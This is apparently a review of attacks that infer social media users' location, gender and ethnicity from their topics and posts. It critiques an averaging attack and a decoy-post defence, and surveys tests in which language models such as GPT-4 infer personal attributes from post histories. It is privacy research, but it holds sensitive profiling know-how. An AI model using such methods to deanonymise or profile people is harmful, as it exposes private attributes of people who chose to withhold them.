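This rule can give strange results when k is more than 2. Suppose a profile is 45% California, 44% Texas and 5% New York. California is 40 points ahead of New York, the third state, so the attack counts as a success, even though the attacker has almost no reason to prefer California to Texas. An attacker who has to name one state would do better to compare the first share with the second, as Han and colleagues found in 2014.

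The rule also ignores the base rate. Men wrote 66% of the posts in the 2017 sample. If a user's topics all have that same mix, "male" leads by 32 points and the attack counts as a success, even though the topics add no information about the user's gender. Success here means that the attacker is confident, whether or not the guess is correct.

### Two million topics from 2017

Zakhary and colleagues collected a random 1% sample of all tweets from 2017 and extracted 2,126,791 different topics. They sorted the posts by two genders, five ethnic groups (White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American) and fifty states, which makes 500 combinations, such as white women in Texas.

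To show how topics differ, they ranked four of the most common combinations by how much each posted about a topic. A rank of 1 means that this group posted more than any of the other 499:

| Topic | Times observed | White men, California | White women, California | White men, Texas | White women, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #actor | 725 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| #cowboys | 797 | 5 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
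| #diy | 1,987 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| #etsy | 2,739 | 6 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| #teen | 7,094 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 4 |

The states for #actor and #cowboys are as expected, and women plausibly post more about Etsy, a website where people sell handmade goods. But ranks do not show how far apart the groups are. White men in California came fifth for #cowboys, perhaps only because so many of them use Twitter.

The other difficulty is that many topics have few posts behind them. Only posts with a location tag can be assigned to a state, and the sample contained 6,864,300 of these, or about three per topic. The true average is higher because a post can mention several topics, but most posts will be about popular topics, leaving very few for the rest. A topic with a single location-tagged post appears to belong entirely to one of the 500 groups.

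Zakhary and colleagues note that estimates improve with more posts, but they set no minimum. Georgiou and colleagues, in earlier work on focused groups, required at least 50 mentions, but even that is a small sample. If 15 of 50 people who post about a topic are Texan, the share is 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The attack needs a lead of only 10 points, which chance alone could produce.

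### Four bands of connection strength

Connection strength measures how much a topic reveals. It is the gap, in percentage points, between the group that posts most about the topic and the k-th group. Zakhary and colleagues divide topics into four bands. In the table below, the first three examples use all 500 groups and a k of 3, and the last uses only gender and a k of 2:

| Band | Gap (points) | Example | Top group's share | k-th group's share | Gap in the example |
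|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0–10 | #GiveAway | 3.94% | – | Under 4 |
| Weak | 10–20 | #2a | 14.03% | 3.45% | 10.6 |
| Mild | 20–30 | #Disney | 33.93% | 6.19% | 27.7 |
| Strong | 30–100 | #gowarriors | 71.5% | 28.5% | 43 |

People everywhere post #GiveAway, roughly in proportion to state populations. Some groups post #2a, which refers to the Second Amendment right to bear arms, much more than others. The paper calls #Disney a strong topic, but its gap of 27.7 points is mild by the paper's own table. The topic could become strong with a larger k, the number of values the user wants to hide among, because the comparison would then use a smaller group and the gap would widen. The gap exceeds 30 points once the k-th group's share falls below 3.93%. A topic's band therefore depends on the user's choice of k as well as on the topic.

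The same cut-offs also mean different things for different attributes. If 500 groups posted equally, each would have 0.2% of the posts, so the top group for #2a has about 70 times an equal share, yet the connection counts as "weak". For gender, a split of 66% to 34% counts as "strong", although that was the average for the whole sample. The hashtag #gowarriors, which supports a Californian basketball team, has a gap of 43 points between men and women, but its 71.5% male share is only 5.5 points above the base rate, so it is little help in predicting whether a particular poster is a man.

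Conversely, a topic can help reveal gender even when its gap is zero. If men write 66% of all posts but only half of those about a certain topic, women post about it nearly twice as often as men do, relative to their numbers. By naive Bayes, someone who has posted about three unrelated topics like this has a 79% chance of being a woman. Zakhary and colleagues would class all three topics as negligible, and averaging them would put the chance at 50%.

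An attacker would benefit from knowing how many topics are strong. In one experiment on location, Zakhary and colleagues used 4,707 weak, 1,984 mild and 1,106 strong topics, so 14% were strong. But they left out negligible topics, and most topics are probably negligible. If so, strong topics would make up a much smaller share of everything a person posts about.

### The Asian men of #Disney

According to the paper, 33.93% of those who write about #Disney are Asian men who live in Florida, where Disney World is. The location is plausible. When Disney asked visitors to tweet photographs from its American parks under the tag #DisneySide, Georgiou and colleagues found that most of the first day's posts came from Anaheim and Orlando, where the parks are. But many of the people posting must have been on holiday, so a post from Florida does not show that its writer lives there.

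The gender and ethnicity are much harder to believe. In Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's survey, only about 4% of American Twitter users were Asian. If Florida had 15% of the located posts, as California did, and men wrote two thirds of them, Asian men in Florida would have written about 0.4% of all posts. They would then have to post about #Disney at more than 80 times the average rate. Asian women and white families go to the same park, yet the third-largest group had only 6.19% of the posts. Georgiou and colleagues also found that popular culture usually attracted more women than men.

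Random classifier errors could not explain the figure, because they spread posts over many groups and make a topic look less distinctive than it is. Suppose women write 90% of the posts on a topic and a classifier recognises each gender correctly 68% of the time, about as often as Burger and colleagues' did from a single tweet. The measured share of women would be 0.90 × 0.68 + 0.10 × 0.32 = 64%, and the gap between the genders would shrink from 80 points to 29. For errors to produce a peak like the one for #Disney, the classifier would have to make the same mistake repeatedly.

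It might do that if a few accounts wrote a large part of the posts. Zakhary and colleagues' formula counts posts, so an account that tweets the tag 100 times has 100 times the influence of one that tweets it once. For example, an automated account in Orlando might write 330 of 1,000 located posts about #Disney, all in much the same words. If the classifier attributed those words to an Asian man, a third of the posters would seem to be Asian men in Florida. Counting each account once would reduce this share to 1 in 671, or 0.15%, if each of the other posts came from a different person. Georgiou and colleagues counted accounts this way in their 2017 attack to keep spam from distorting the results.

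The published figures are not enough to determine the cause of the peak, because they omit the number of accounts and the number of #Disney posts. A few busy accounts with wrong labels seem the most likely explanation, since they would explain both the size of the peak and the improbable group. Whatever the cause, an attacker who trusted the figure would guess "Asian man in Florida" for everyone who posts about Disney, and would be wrong about nearly all of them.

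### An unidentified ethnicity classifier

It is also unclear which classifier supplied the ethnicity labels. The paper credits Schwartz and colleagues with the language models for both gender and ethnicity, but their study predicted gender, age and five personality traits, not ethnicity. Their research group, the World Well-Being Project, publishes word lists that anyone can use to classify text, but the demographic lists in its *Lexica* are for age and gender.

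The paper also cites Georgiou and colleagues' work on focused groups. The report version of that work lists ten attributes, including location, political party and favourite hockey team, but mentions ethnicity only as an example of an attribute the method could handle. The ethnicity labels must therefore have come from another model, whose accuracy nobody can look up.

The gender labels have a known source, but they may be less accurate than the 91.9% that Schwartz and colleagues reported. Everyone in their test had written at least 1,000 words, whereas Zakhary and colleagues had only a 1% sample of tweets. Someone who tweeted 1,000 times in 2017 would have had about ten tweets in the sample, and most people would have had fewer. With so little text, the classifier probably made many more mistakes.

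The states are the most reliable part of the data, because they come from location tags instead of a classifier.

### Averaging compared with naive Bayes

In 2017 Georgiou and colleagues had combined topics by multiplication. El Abbadi worked on both attacks, but the 2019 paper doesn't explain the change to averaging. This change can make a large difference to the result.

Suppose that a platform has users in only three states. A user has posted about four ordinary topics, whose posters match the platform's base rates, and has also posted #cowboys and #rodeo:

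| | California | Texas | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Each of the four ordinary topics | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| #cowboys | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| #rodeo | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| **Average of the six topics** | 41.7% | 41.7% | 16.7% |
| **Naive Bayes** | 7.6% | 89.2% | 3.2% |

The average is (4 × 50 + 20 + 30) ÷ 6 = 41.7% for California and (4 × 30 + 70 + 60) ÷ 6 = 41.7% for Texas, so the attacker can't choose between them. With a k of 3, the attack would still count as a success, because both states are 25 points ahead of New York.

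In naive Bayes, the factor for each topic is the state's share of the topic divided by the state's base rate. For an ordinary topic this factor is 1, so only the two distinctive topics affect the scores:

California: 0.50 × (0.20 ÷ 0.50) × (0.30 ÷ 0.50) = 0.12

Texas: 0.30 × (0.70 ÷ 0.30) × (0.60 ÷ 0.30) = 1.40

New York: 0.20 × (0.10 ÷ 0.20) × (0.10 ÷ 0.20) = 0.05

The scores add up to 1.57, and Texas has 1.40 ÷ 1.57 = 89% of the total.

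Averaging does worse here because it dilutes the two informative topics with four uninformative ones. With #cowboys and #rodeo alone, the average for Texas would be 65%. Each ordinary topic pulls it back towards the base rate of 30%, and after a fifth, California has the highest average. By the twentieth, Texas has fallen to 33%, although none of the topics suggest that the user lives elsewhere. Naive Bayes would still put Texas at 89%. People who post about many things are therefore harder to classify by averaging, even when their posts contain just as many clues.

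An attacker can reduce the dilution by discarding topics whose distribution is close to the base rate, much as Cheng and colleagues improved their results by filtering out non-local words. Even then, the average cannot exceed the share in the most revealing topic. A third topic with 65% Texans would leave the average at 65%, whereas a naive Bayes estimate would rise because the topic is further evidence.

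Naive Bayes has the opposite weakness, because it overcounts related topics. If everyone who posts #rodeo also posts #cowboys, 60% of the people who post both are Texan. The average of the two tags, 65%, is much closer to that figure than the 89% from naive Bayes. The problem is realistic, since white women in Texas ranked first for both #etsy and #diy in the 2017 data. Zakhary and colleagues link the two tags because people sell do-it-yourself projects on Etsy.

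Zeros also do more harm in a product than in an average. If none of the posts collected about a topic came from New York, naive Bayes multiplies New York's score by zero, and the score stays at zero whatever the user's other topics are. In an average, one zero only lowers the score. With 500 groups and a few posts per topic, zeros would be very common, so an attacker who multiplies needs smoothing as well as reliable base rates. Averaging needs neither, which makes it easier to use on sparse data.

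### Averaging on users with known locations

Wing and Baldridge (2011), in *Simple Supervised Document Geolocation with Geodesic Grids*, compared the two approaches on people whose location they knew. They used 380,000 tweets by 9,500 users in the continental United States and took the location of each user's first tweet as the ground truth. They divided the map into squares, trained on 5,685 of the users, and predicted the square for others from the words in their tweets:

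| Method | Median error (km) | Average error (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match of word frequencies | 479 | 967 |
| Naive Bayes | 528 | 989 |
| Averaging | 659 | 1,184 |
| Always guessing the square with the most users | 726 | 1,141 |
| Guessing at random | 1,217 | 1,588 |

Averaging had a higher median and average error than naive Bayes. Its median error was only slightly lower than from always guessing the busiest square, and its average error was slightly higher. Each method used the square size that had worked best for it in earlier trials, which for averaging was a coarse ten degrees. The most accurate method compared the mix of words in a user's tweets with the mix in each square and chose the most similar square. Wing and Baldridge believe it did well because it gives the most weight to the words the user wrote, and less to a square's unspecific vocabulary.

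They also tried the methods on Wikipedia articles about places and events, which contain far more local words than tweets do. Averaging had a median error of 24 km, compared with 15.5 km for naive Bayes. But its mean error was 1,421 km, compared with 314 km for naive Bayes, so averaging put some articles very far from their true location.

The experiment tests the 2019 attack fairly closely, with two differences. It averaged words, most of which are less distinctive than hashtags, so dilution may have been worse than it would be for topics. But it also corrected for the amount of text from each square, so a populous area did not rank first merely because more people tweeted there. Zakhary and colleagues' formula has no such correction, so it would be more biased towards large states.

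Zakhary and colleagues never checked their attack's guesses against users with known attributes. They simulated new profiles for white men and women in California and Texas, started each with a post about one topic, and measured how the average changed as they added decoy posts. These experiments can show whether a defence lowers the attacker's confidence, but not how often the attacker would have been right without it. The researchers could have tested this by taking real users who disclose their gender and state, building the topic distributions from other people's posts, and counting the correct guesses. Without such a test, the averaging attack has no accuracy figure to compare with the 82% for trending topics or the 56% to 76% for Instagram venues.

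### What makes an inference stronger or weaker

Several of the factors that decide how much an attacker can learn apply whether the attacker averages or multiplies:

| Factor | Stronger inference | Weaker inference |
|---|---|---|
| Topic distribution | Far from the base rate | Close to the base rate |
| The user's revealing topics | Several on unrelated subjects | One, or several about the same event |
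| The user's other topics | The classifier filters them out | The classifier averages them in |
| Posts behind each distribution | Many accounts, each counted once | A handful of posts, or one busy account |
| Labels used for training | Stated by the users themselves | Guessed by a classifier from a few words |
| People who post about the topic | Mostly residents | Visitors and distant fans |
| Age of the data | From the same days as the user's posts | From before the topic changed its audience |
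| Other information | The user's friends, photograph or name | Topics only |
| The user's precautions | None | Decoy posts that point to other values |

Some of these factors conflict. Rare topics are often the most revealing, but they have the fewest posts from which to estimate a distribution. Wing and Baldridge's tweets came with a list of words that at least 40 users had written, which excluded "kirkland" and "redmond", two towns near Seattle that would have helped to locate the first user in the data. When they lowered the minimum to five users, the average error of their best method fell from 982 to 892 km in a preliminary trial. With no minimum, it rose to 969 km, presumably because words that only one or two people had used were too unreliable. On Instagram, adding more tags to a post likewise helped the attacker only up to a point.

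A user's friends are the most important source of information that the averaging attack leaves out. Zakhary and colleagues acknowledge that a user whose friends mostly live in New York City probably lives there too. Someone who posts only about #GiveAway could still reveal their home city through the accounts they follow.

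## Adding decoy posts to hide an attribute, 2017 to 2019

A decoy post is one that a user writes to mislead the classifier. Her other posts stay as they are, whereas Tagvisor changes their hashtags. In *LocBorg* (2017), Zakhary, Sahin and colleagues outlined a program that would suggest decoys to users who want to hide their location. *Privacy Cyborg*, a demonstration program from the same year, only warned users when their topics put an attribute at risk. In 2019 Zakhary and colleagues built a prototype called Aegis, which can hide gender or ethnicity as well as location.

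The aim is to hide one attribute without driving away followers interested in the others. An activist in New York who posts under #NoBanNoWall, a tag opposing President Trump's travel ban and border wall, could hide her state by posting about whatever is popular in Texas. But those topics might include #BuildTheWall, which would baffle her followers. LocBorg would instead suggest posting about #NoBanNoWall protests in other states.

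Aegis is based on "chaffing and winnowing", a method in which a sender mixes real messages with fake ones and the recipient uses a shared secret to discard the fakes. A user with a public account cannot share such a secret with her followers, because the attacker may be one of them. Her genuine followers therefore have to read the decoys too.

### Choosing topics from a tree

Aegis finds decoys by sorting topics into a tree, with the attributes the user is willing to show at the upper levels and those she wants to hide at the bottom. Suppose a white Democratic woman in California wants to hide only her state. The tree divides topics by party, then ethnicity, then gender and finally state. Her attributes lead to the topics that white Democratic women in California post most about. Her decoys come from neighbouring branches, such as the topics of white Democratic women in Illinois and New York.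 A topic with no clear leaning towards any state, such as #Trump, doesn't go into a state's branch.

Zakhary and colleagues write that this guarantees decoys that fit the user's public image. But the version they tested had levels only for gender, ethnicity and state. Without a level for party, it could have suggested #BuildTheWall to a white Democrat. The tree also matches people by demographic group, and two white women in different states may have few interests in common. Any errors in the labels also carry over to the suggestions. Given the implausible figures for #Disney, Aegis could recommend that tag to an Asian man who wanted to look as if he lived in Florida.

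### Timing and frequency

LocBorg describes two ways an attacker could tell the decoys from real posts. The first uses timing. If a user publishes a real post and several decoys straight after it, the attacker can pick out the first post in each burst and ignore the rest. To prevent this, LocBorg would queue each day's posts and release them at random times over a day. Aegis also publishes real posts and decoys in random order.

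The delay matters on Twitter because tweets are read quickly. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) estimated in *The Half-Life of a Tweet* that a typical tweet gets half its views within about 80 minutes. A comment posted five hours after a goal will reach people when most have stopped reading about the match. It may also reveal that the user is queuing posts.

The second counterattack counts how often each state appears in a user's posts. Suppose a Californian writes 100 posts on Californian topics and adds three decoys to each, about states picked at random. The 300 decoys are spread over 49 states, about six for each, so California stands out with 100. LocBorg would instead use the same three states every time, such as Montana, Texas and Illinois, so California and each decoy state would have 100 posts.

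Even when a user hides among a fixed set of states, one state can be much more likely than the others. Zakhary and colleagues criticize older methods of hiding a user among several places for this, but the problem also applies to LocBorg. California has about 39 million people and Montana about one million. If users in all four states were equally likely to choose this set, an attacker could estimate the chance that a user is in California at nearly a half, and in Montana at about 1%.

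### How many decoys it takes

In their simulations, Zakhary and colleagues started with one post and added decoys until the leading value was less than 10 points ahead of the k-th (k being the number of values to hide among):

| Hidden attribute | Connection strength of the first topic | Topics tested | k | Decoys needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Weak | 4,707 | 3 | 1 |
| State | Strong | 1,106 | 3 | 4 |
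| State | Strong | 621 | 7 | More than 5 |
| Gender | Strong | 40 | 2 | 3 |

Topics with a negligible connection needed no decoys. The estimates for the attributes that the user wanted to keep public hardly changed.

With four decoys, the user writes five posts for every one she wanted to write. She might need fewer later, because a new topic has less effect on the average of a long history, but the tests covered only the first post. At X's current price of half a cent per post, the 6.9 million location-tagged posts in the 2017 sample would cost about $34,000.

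It is also unclear how many people would be willing to post decoys. In 2014 Chen, Boreli and colleagues asked 158 people about adding films to their profile to hide their gender or relationship status (*On the Effectiveness of Obfuscation Techniques in Online Social Networks*). Respondents preferred popular and well-rated films. Of the 65 who left a comment, 12 would accept only films that suited the image they wanted to present, and some others did not want to add anything that wasn't genuine. Writing a post takes more effort than adding a film, so decoy posts would probably put off more people.

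### The #gowarriors example

One of the simulated users is a white man in California who posts #gowarriors and wants to hide his gender. Aegis suggests topics that it links to white women in California:

| Topics posted so far | Lead of "male" (points) |
|---|---|
| #gowarriors | 43 |
| + #womenintech | 19 |
| + #organicfood | 11 |
| + #bodybuilding | 7 |

The lead is now below 10 points, so Aegis counts his gender as hidden. But most of the drop comes from averaging over four topics instead of one. The averages imply that women's share of the posts on the three decoy topics was only about 5 points higher than men's. Three balanced topics would have reduced the lead to 43 ÷ 4, or about 11 points.

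A 7-point lead still puts "male" ahead, by 53.5% to 46.5%, so an attacker who always picks the value with the higher percentage would be right. Aegis counts this as a failed attack, on the assumption that the attacker will not act on such a small lead. It stops suggesting decoys once the lead is small enough, which may often leave the true value ahead.

Naive Bayes would give a very different answer from the same posts, because it accounts for men having written 66% of all posts in the sample. With three unrelated decoys, each with 52.5% of its posts by women, it would give an 80% probability that this man is a woman. The other attacker would correctly guess that he is a man, but with little confidence.

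### A Texan with a Californian decoy

Decoys can mislead both attackers if they point strongly enough to another value. Take the imaginary platform with users in only three states, and a Texan who has posted #cowboys and one decoy about California:

| | California | Texas | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| #cowboys | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Californian decoy | 80% | 10% | 10% |
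| **Average of the two topics** | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| **Naive Bayes** | 53% | 39% | 8% |

The naive Bayes scores are 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.50 = 0.32 for California, 0.70 × 0.10 ÷ 0.30 = 0.23 for Texas and 0.10 × 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05 for New York. Either way, the attacker guesses California.

With a k of 3, Aegis would still count the Texan's location as exposed, because California is 40 points ahead of New York. Suppose she adds a decoy with 80% of its posts from New York and 10% from each of the other states. The averages become 37% for California, 33% for New York and 30% for Texas, which is close enough to meet Aegis's requirement. Naive Bayes now gives New York 59% and Texas 23%, so its guess is wrong again, but it still rates the three states as far from equally likely.

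An attacker who can identify and remove the decoys is left with only #cowboys, which gives a 70% probability that the user is in Texas. The defence therefore works only if attackers can't tell the decoys from the real posts.

### Style, old posts and friends

Writing style could reveal which posts are decoys, so Aegis requires users to write the decoys in their own words. Zakhary and colleagues suggested that a language model might later learn a user's style and write them instead.

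Recent experiments suggest that it is difficult to get a language model to write decoys in a user's own style. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, gave GPT-4o samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite someone else's text in that style. The results did not get past software that checks whether two texts have the same author. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tried six newer models on product reviews by 100 people. Most of them failed, and the most successful, Gemini 3 Pro, had copied many sentences and phrases from the samples. Both experiments relied on prompts alone, so a model trained on one user's posts might do better. Single tweets are also much shorter than the texts in these tests, so it is harder to judge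 who wrote them. A user could instead have the model write both her real posts and the decoys, but then her followers would no longer be reading her own words.

Decoy posts might also differ from real ones in subject. The program TrackMeNot hides a person's web searches among automatic ones. *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could distinguish the automatic searches from real ones with 72% to 84% accuracy. The real searches came from a dataset published in 2006, so the classifiers may have relied partly on differences in date.

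Aegis works only for new profiles, because an attacker can classify a user from only the posts made before the first decoy. It therefore can't protect most people who already have an account, unless they delete their old posts and nobody has kept a copy.

Decoy posts also don't change a user's friends, whose locations can suggest where the user lives. For X users who could not be located in other ways, *Not in My Backyard* (2025) used the most common location among the accounts they followed or that followed them. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026), a study of the platform Truth Social, used friends to assign 8,451 users to a state, but gave these locations a confidence score of 0.1, compared with 1.0 for locations from account data. Zakhary and colleagues suggested that Aegis could also recommend that users follow similar people in other states.

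### An attacker who knows the program

Anyone can download a program like Aegis and see what it recommends. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could collect its suggestions and filter them out.

The attacker could also retrain the classifier on profiles that contain decoys. Chen and colleagues simulated this with public Facebook profiles, inferring users' gender. When one user added misleading films, the classifier was right 45% of the time. When 10% of users did the same and the classifier learned from the altered profiles, its accuracy on those users rose to 75%. So many men had added the same "female" films that most people who listed them were now men. Regularly updating the films recommended as decoys reduced the problem but did not remove it.

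This attack works only if the attacker knows the real gender of some users who post decoys, as a platform might. It would work less well for location, because people who are hiding their state don't tag their posts with it.

When an attribute has only two values, an attacker may reverse a classifier's guesses. *BlurM(or)e* (Strucks, Slokom and Larson, 2019) examined BlurMe, a program that hides gender by adding film ratings typical of the other gender. BlurMe had reduced a classifier's accuracy from 80.2% to 2.5%, but an attacker who knew about it could reverse every answer and be right 97.5% of the time. The added ratings were also easy to notice, since one film had about ten times as many ratings as before. The paper's improved version limited this increase to a doubling and reduced the accuracy of the paper's own classifier from 76% to 19%. An attacker who reversed those answers would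 still be right 81% of the time, more often than the classifier was with no defence.

### Testing a defence on other classifiers

Zakhary and colleagues evaluated Aegis only with the same averaging formula it uses to choose decoys, so their results do not show how well it would protect a real person from a different classifier.

Jia and Gong (2018) had already tested a similar defence more strictly in *AttriGuard*. They used the app ratings of Google Play users whose city they knew, and tried to hide which of 25 cities each had lived in. Without a defence, three standard classifiers identified the city correctly for 39% to 44% of users, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common city. Changing three or four ratings per user reduced several classifiers' accuracy to below 10%, including some of a different type from the one used to choose the changes. The defence also worked against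 classifiers designed to resist it, but Jia and Gong acknowledge that a better way of detecting the changes might defeat it.

Decoys that fool one classifier do not always fool another. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, added decoy searches to the records of 16 synthetic people to hide when they usually woke up and went to sleep. The targeted method's correct answers fell from 21 out of 32 to 11, but those of a second method, which estimated the same hours from medians, rose from 16 to 18.

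## Language models that read whole post histories, from 2023

Most of the classifiers described so far depend on statistics about who writes what, which someone has to gather from many other users' posts. Since 2023 an attacker has been able to skip this work by using a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such a model learns much of the same information when its developers train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. The attacker only has to paste in one person's posts and ask where that person lives.

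*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a comment about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, placed the writer in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. A word-counting classifier could have made the connection only if its training data included enough uses of the phrase by people whose location was known.

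The same researchers checked whether GPT-4 had learned population statistics in addition to local vocabulary. They took census records of 1,000 New York residents born outside the United States and gave the model a few facts about each, such as home district, income and occupation. GPT-4 estimated place of birth, income and sex almost as well as a classifier trained on about 100,000 such records. For race and education, it also did better than always guessing the most common value.

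### Combining weak clues

Suppose that an account with no real name or photograph has published these posts over a year:

- "Ferry was late again, so I missed the start of my shift."
- "My ballot has been on the kitchen table for a week. Taking it to the drop box tomorrow."
- "$95 tax on a $900 sofa!"
- "What a fourth quarter #GoHawks"
- "My lola cried when she saw me in the bridesmaid's dress."

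Seattle Seahawks fans and University of Iowa fans both use #GoHawks, so the hashtag's topic distribution would have at least two peaks. The ferry makes Iowa unlikely. A sales tax of about 10.5% fits Seattle, but also Chicago and parts of California. Washington State and California mail every registered voter a ballot, but Illinois does not. Seattle fits all four posts. In the fifth, "lola" is Tagalog for "grandmother" and "bridesmaid" usually refers to a woman, so the author is probably a woman with Filipino relatives.

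Naive Bayes could reach the same city if it had the right figures, but it would overstate the probability because the clues overlap. If one user in 40 lives in Washington, the odds are 1 to 39 before any evidence. If Washingtonians are 20 times as likely as others to write about commuting by ferry, 5 times as likely to mention a ballot at home and 15 times as likely to post #GoHawks, the odds become 1,500 to 39, a probability of 97%. But many ferry commuters outside Washington live in California, where voters also have ballots at home, so the second clue adds less once the first is known.

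A language model processes the posts together and can allow for such overlaps, though it may not do so correctly. It produces a place and an explanation, but the attacker has no counts to check either against. If Lola is the name of the author's landlady, the guess about ethnicity has no support. The model also has no information from after its training, so unless it can search the web, it can't link last night's hashtag to a city, a link that a list of trending topics can supply.

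### The first systematic test, 2023

To measure how well this works, Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 randomly chosen Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The comments came from 381 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, that seemed likely to reveal something personal, many of them about a city or state. The researchers read every profile themselves, recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, and rated each inference for certainty and difficulty. They could see which subreddit a comment came from and search the web in difficult cases. The models received only the text and date of each comment, and the researchers instructed them to reason step by step and give three guesses for each attribute.

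GPT-4's first guess agreed with 85.5% of the 1,066 labels about which the researchers were at least fairly certain, and one of its three guesses agreed with 95.2%. Llama 2, Meta's model, reached 66% in its largest version and 51% in its smallest. GPT-4's results varied considerably by attribute:

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
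| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age (within five years) | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Ethnicity was not among the eight.

Two people took a week, or 112 working hours in total, to read the profiles. GPT-4, running eight requests at once, finished in 27.5 minutes, about 240 times as fast. It cost about $20, or four cents a profile, compared with roughly $2,250 for people paid $20 an hour. Speed and cost are the largest differences from earlier methods of reading a person's posts for clues, because human investigators could already spot clues such as the hook turn but could not read a million profiles.

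The researchers used their own readings of the profiles as ground truth, so the accuracy figures measure how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader, who may also have been wrong. Where two researchers labelled the same profiles and were reasonably certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222, which suggests that some of its apparent errors were due to doubtful labels.

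The test also covers only what a reader could work out from the posts. The researchers had usable labels for about a quarter of the 4,160 possible (eight attributes for each of 520 people). Only 232 people had a location label. GPT-4 matched about 200 of these labels, which is 38% of the whole sample. Its accuracy on the other 288 people is unknown.

A second test avoided this problem for gender. It used 1,900 Twitter users from a research competition, with 100 tweets each and equal numbers of men and women. GPT-4 correctly classified 90.2% of them without any training on the task. The best competition entry in 2018, a classifier trained on 3,000 such users, had reached 82.2% on a different set of people.

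### When users have already given the answer

Some labels in the Reddit test required little inference. Of all the labels, 26% had the lowest difficulty rating, which included comments that more or less stated the answer, such as "I live in Houston". The share was 29% for location and 57% for occupation.

Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026), in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, measured how much such disclosures help. Their location model is a word-weight classifier of the older kind, not a language model, but the problem is the same for both. It estimates where Reddit users live from their words, their subreddits and the hours at which they post. The training data came from 119,019 people who had said where they lived, for example in reply to a question. The researchers tested the model on others who had also done so, then removed the names of cities, states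 and countries from these users' text and tested it again:

| Result for 6,413 American users | Full text | Place names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state | 75.4% | 47.6% |
| Correct state among the top five guesses | 91.1% | 75.4% |
| Within 500 km | 80.3% | 60.7% |
| Median error | 0 km | 211 km |

The distances are measured between the centres of states, so correctly predicting the state counts as zero error. Telling Americans from everyone else hardly depended on place names.

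The second column is the better guide to people who keep their location private. However, the researchers removed clues that even a discreet user may still give, such as a mention of Denver in a post about a football match, which makes these users seem harder to locate than they are. The researchers also removed names only from the text, so regular posts in r/Texas would still have pointed to Texas, which has the opposite effect.

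Hemmatian and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence predicted its accuracy. Confidence ranked the guesses well when the choice was between the United States and elsewhere, with accuracy rising from 78% for the least confident guesses to 97% for the most confident. It was nearly useless for states, where accuracy stayed between 73% and 83% at every level of confidence and the stated probabilities were on average about 50 percentage points too low. An attacker who acted only on probabilities above 75% would probably discard most of the correct states. The researchers recommend ignoring the scores and assuming one error rate for all state labels. They estimate that a label has about a 77% chance of being right for users who mention places explicitly and 52% for those who don't.

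These percentages exclude the model's least certain predictions. When the researchers ran it on 30 million Reddit accounts, it assigned a state to only 1.7 million. It assigned New Jersey about half as many accounts as the state's population would suggest, and Wyoming 4.6 times as many. Reddit may be more popular in some states, but the model may also be placing some New Jersey users in New York, since several of the states with too few accounts share a metropolitan area with a neighbour.

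### Invented profiles

Researchers rarely publish real profiles that reveal personal attributes, so others who want to repeat a test often have to use invented ones. *SynthPAI*, by Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, provides a dataset of invented profiles. One concern is that clues written by one language model will be easy for another to detect.

In the one direct comparison by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 did worse on the synthetic examples (73.7% correct) than on the real profiles (85.5%). However, each synthetic example was a single reply to a question, while a real profile had eleven comments on average. The researchers had also discarded any synthetic example that did not contain the intended clue. Many real profiles contain no such clue, so accuracy on synthetic examples is likely to overstate what an attacker would learn about a random user.

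### Age, gender and race on X

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested ethnicity as well, using 263 American users of X. The researchers started with only the user name and display name, then added the rest of the profile step by step. GPT-5 handled the text and GPT-4o the final step with the picture:

| Information given to the model | Age group | Gender | Race | All three |
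|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 35% | 94% | 69% | 23% |
| + profile description | 44% | 94% | 72% | 30% |
| + one tweet | 51% | 95% | 77% | 40% |
| + two more tweets | 52% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| + profile picture | 58% | 98% | 85% | 49% |

Always choosing the most common value would have been right for 24% of users on age, 56% on gender and 34% on race. As in Burger and colleagues' 2011 study, the name contributed most to predicting gender. Adding the tweets raised accuracy by three percentage points for gender and eight each for age and race. Every step included the names, so the table does not show how well GPT-5 would do on a pseudonymous account. The test also used only three tweets per user, and a model given a whole post history might gain more from the text.

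These users were unusually easy to classify because the researchers dropped anyone whose gender or race seemed unclear. They found users by searching for birthday posts such as "turning 25", which gave a reliable age, and removed those posts before the test. But they judged race mainly from selfies. Adding the profile picture raised accuracy for race from 80% to 85%, but that picture may have been one of the selfies behind the label, in which case the model was repeating the annotators' judgement of the same face. The same step also changed the model, so the picture may not account for the whole gain. The paper gives the number of labelled users as 120 in one place and 263 in another.

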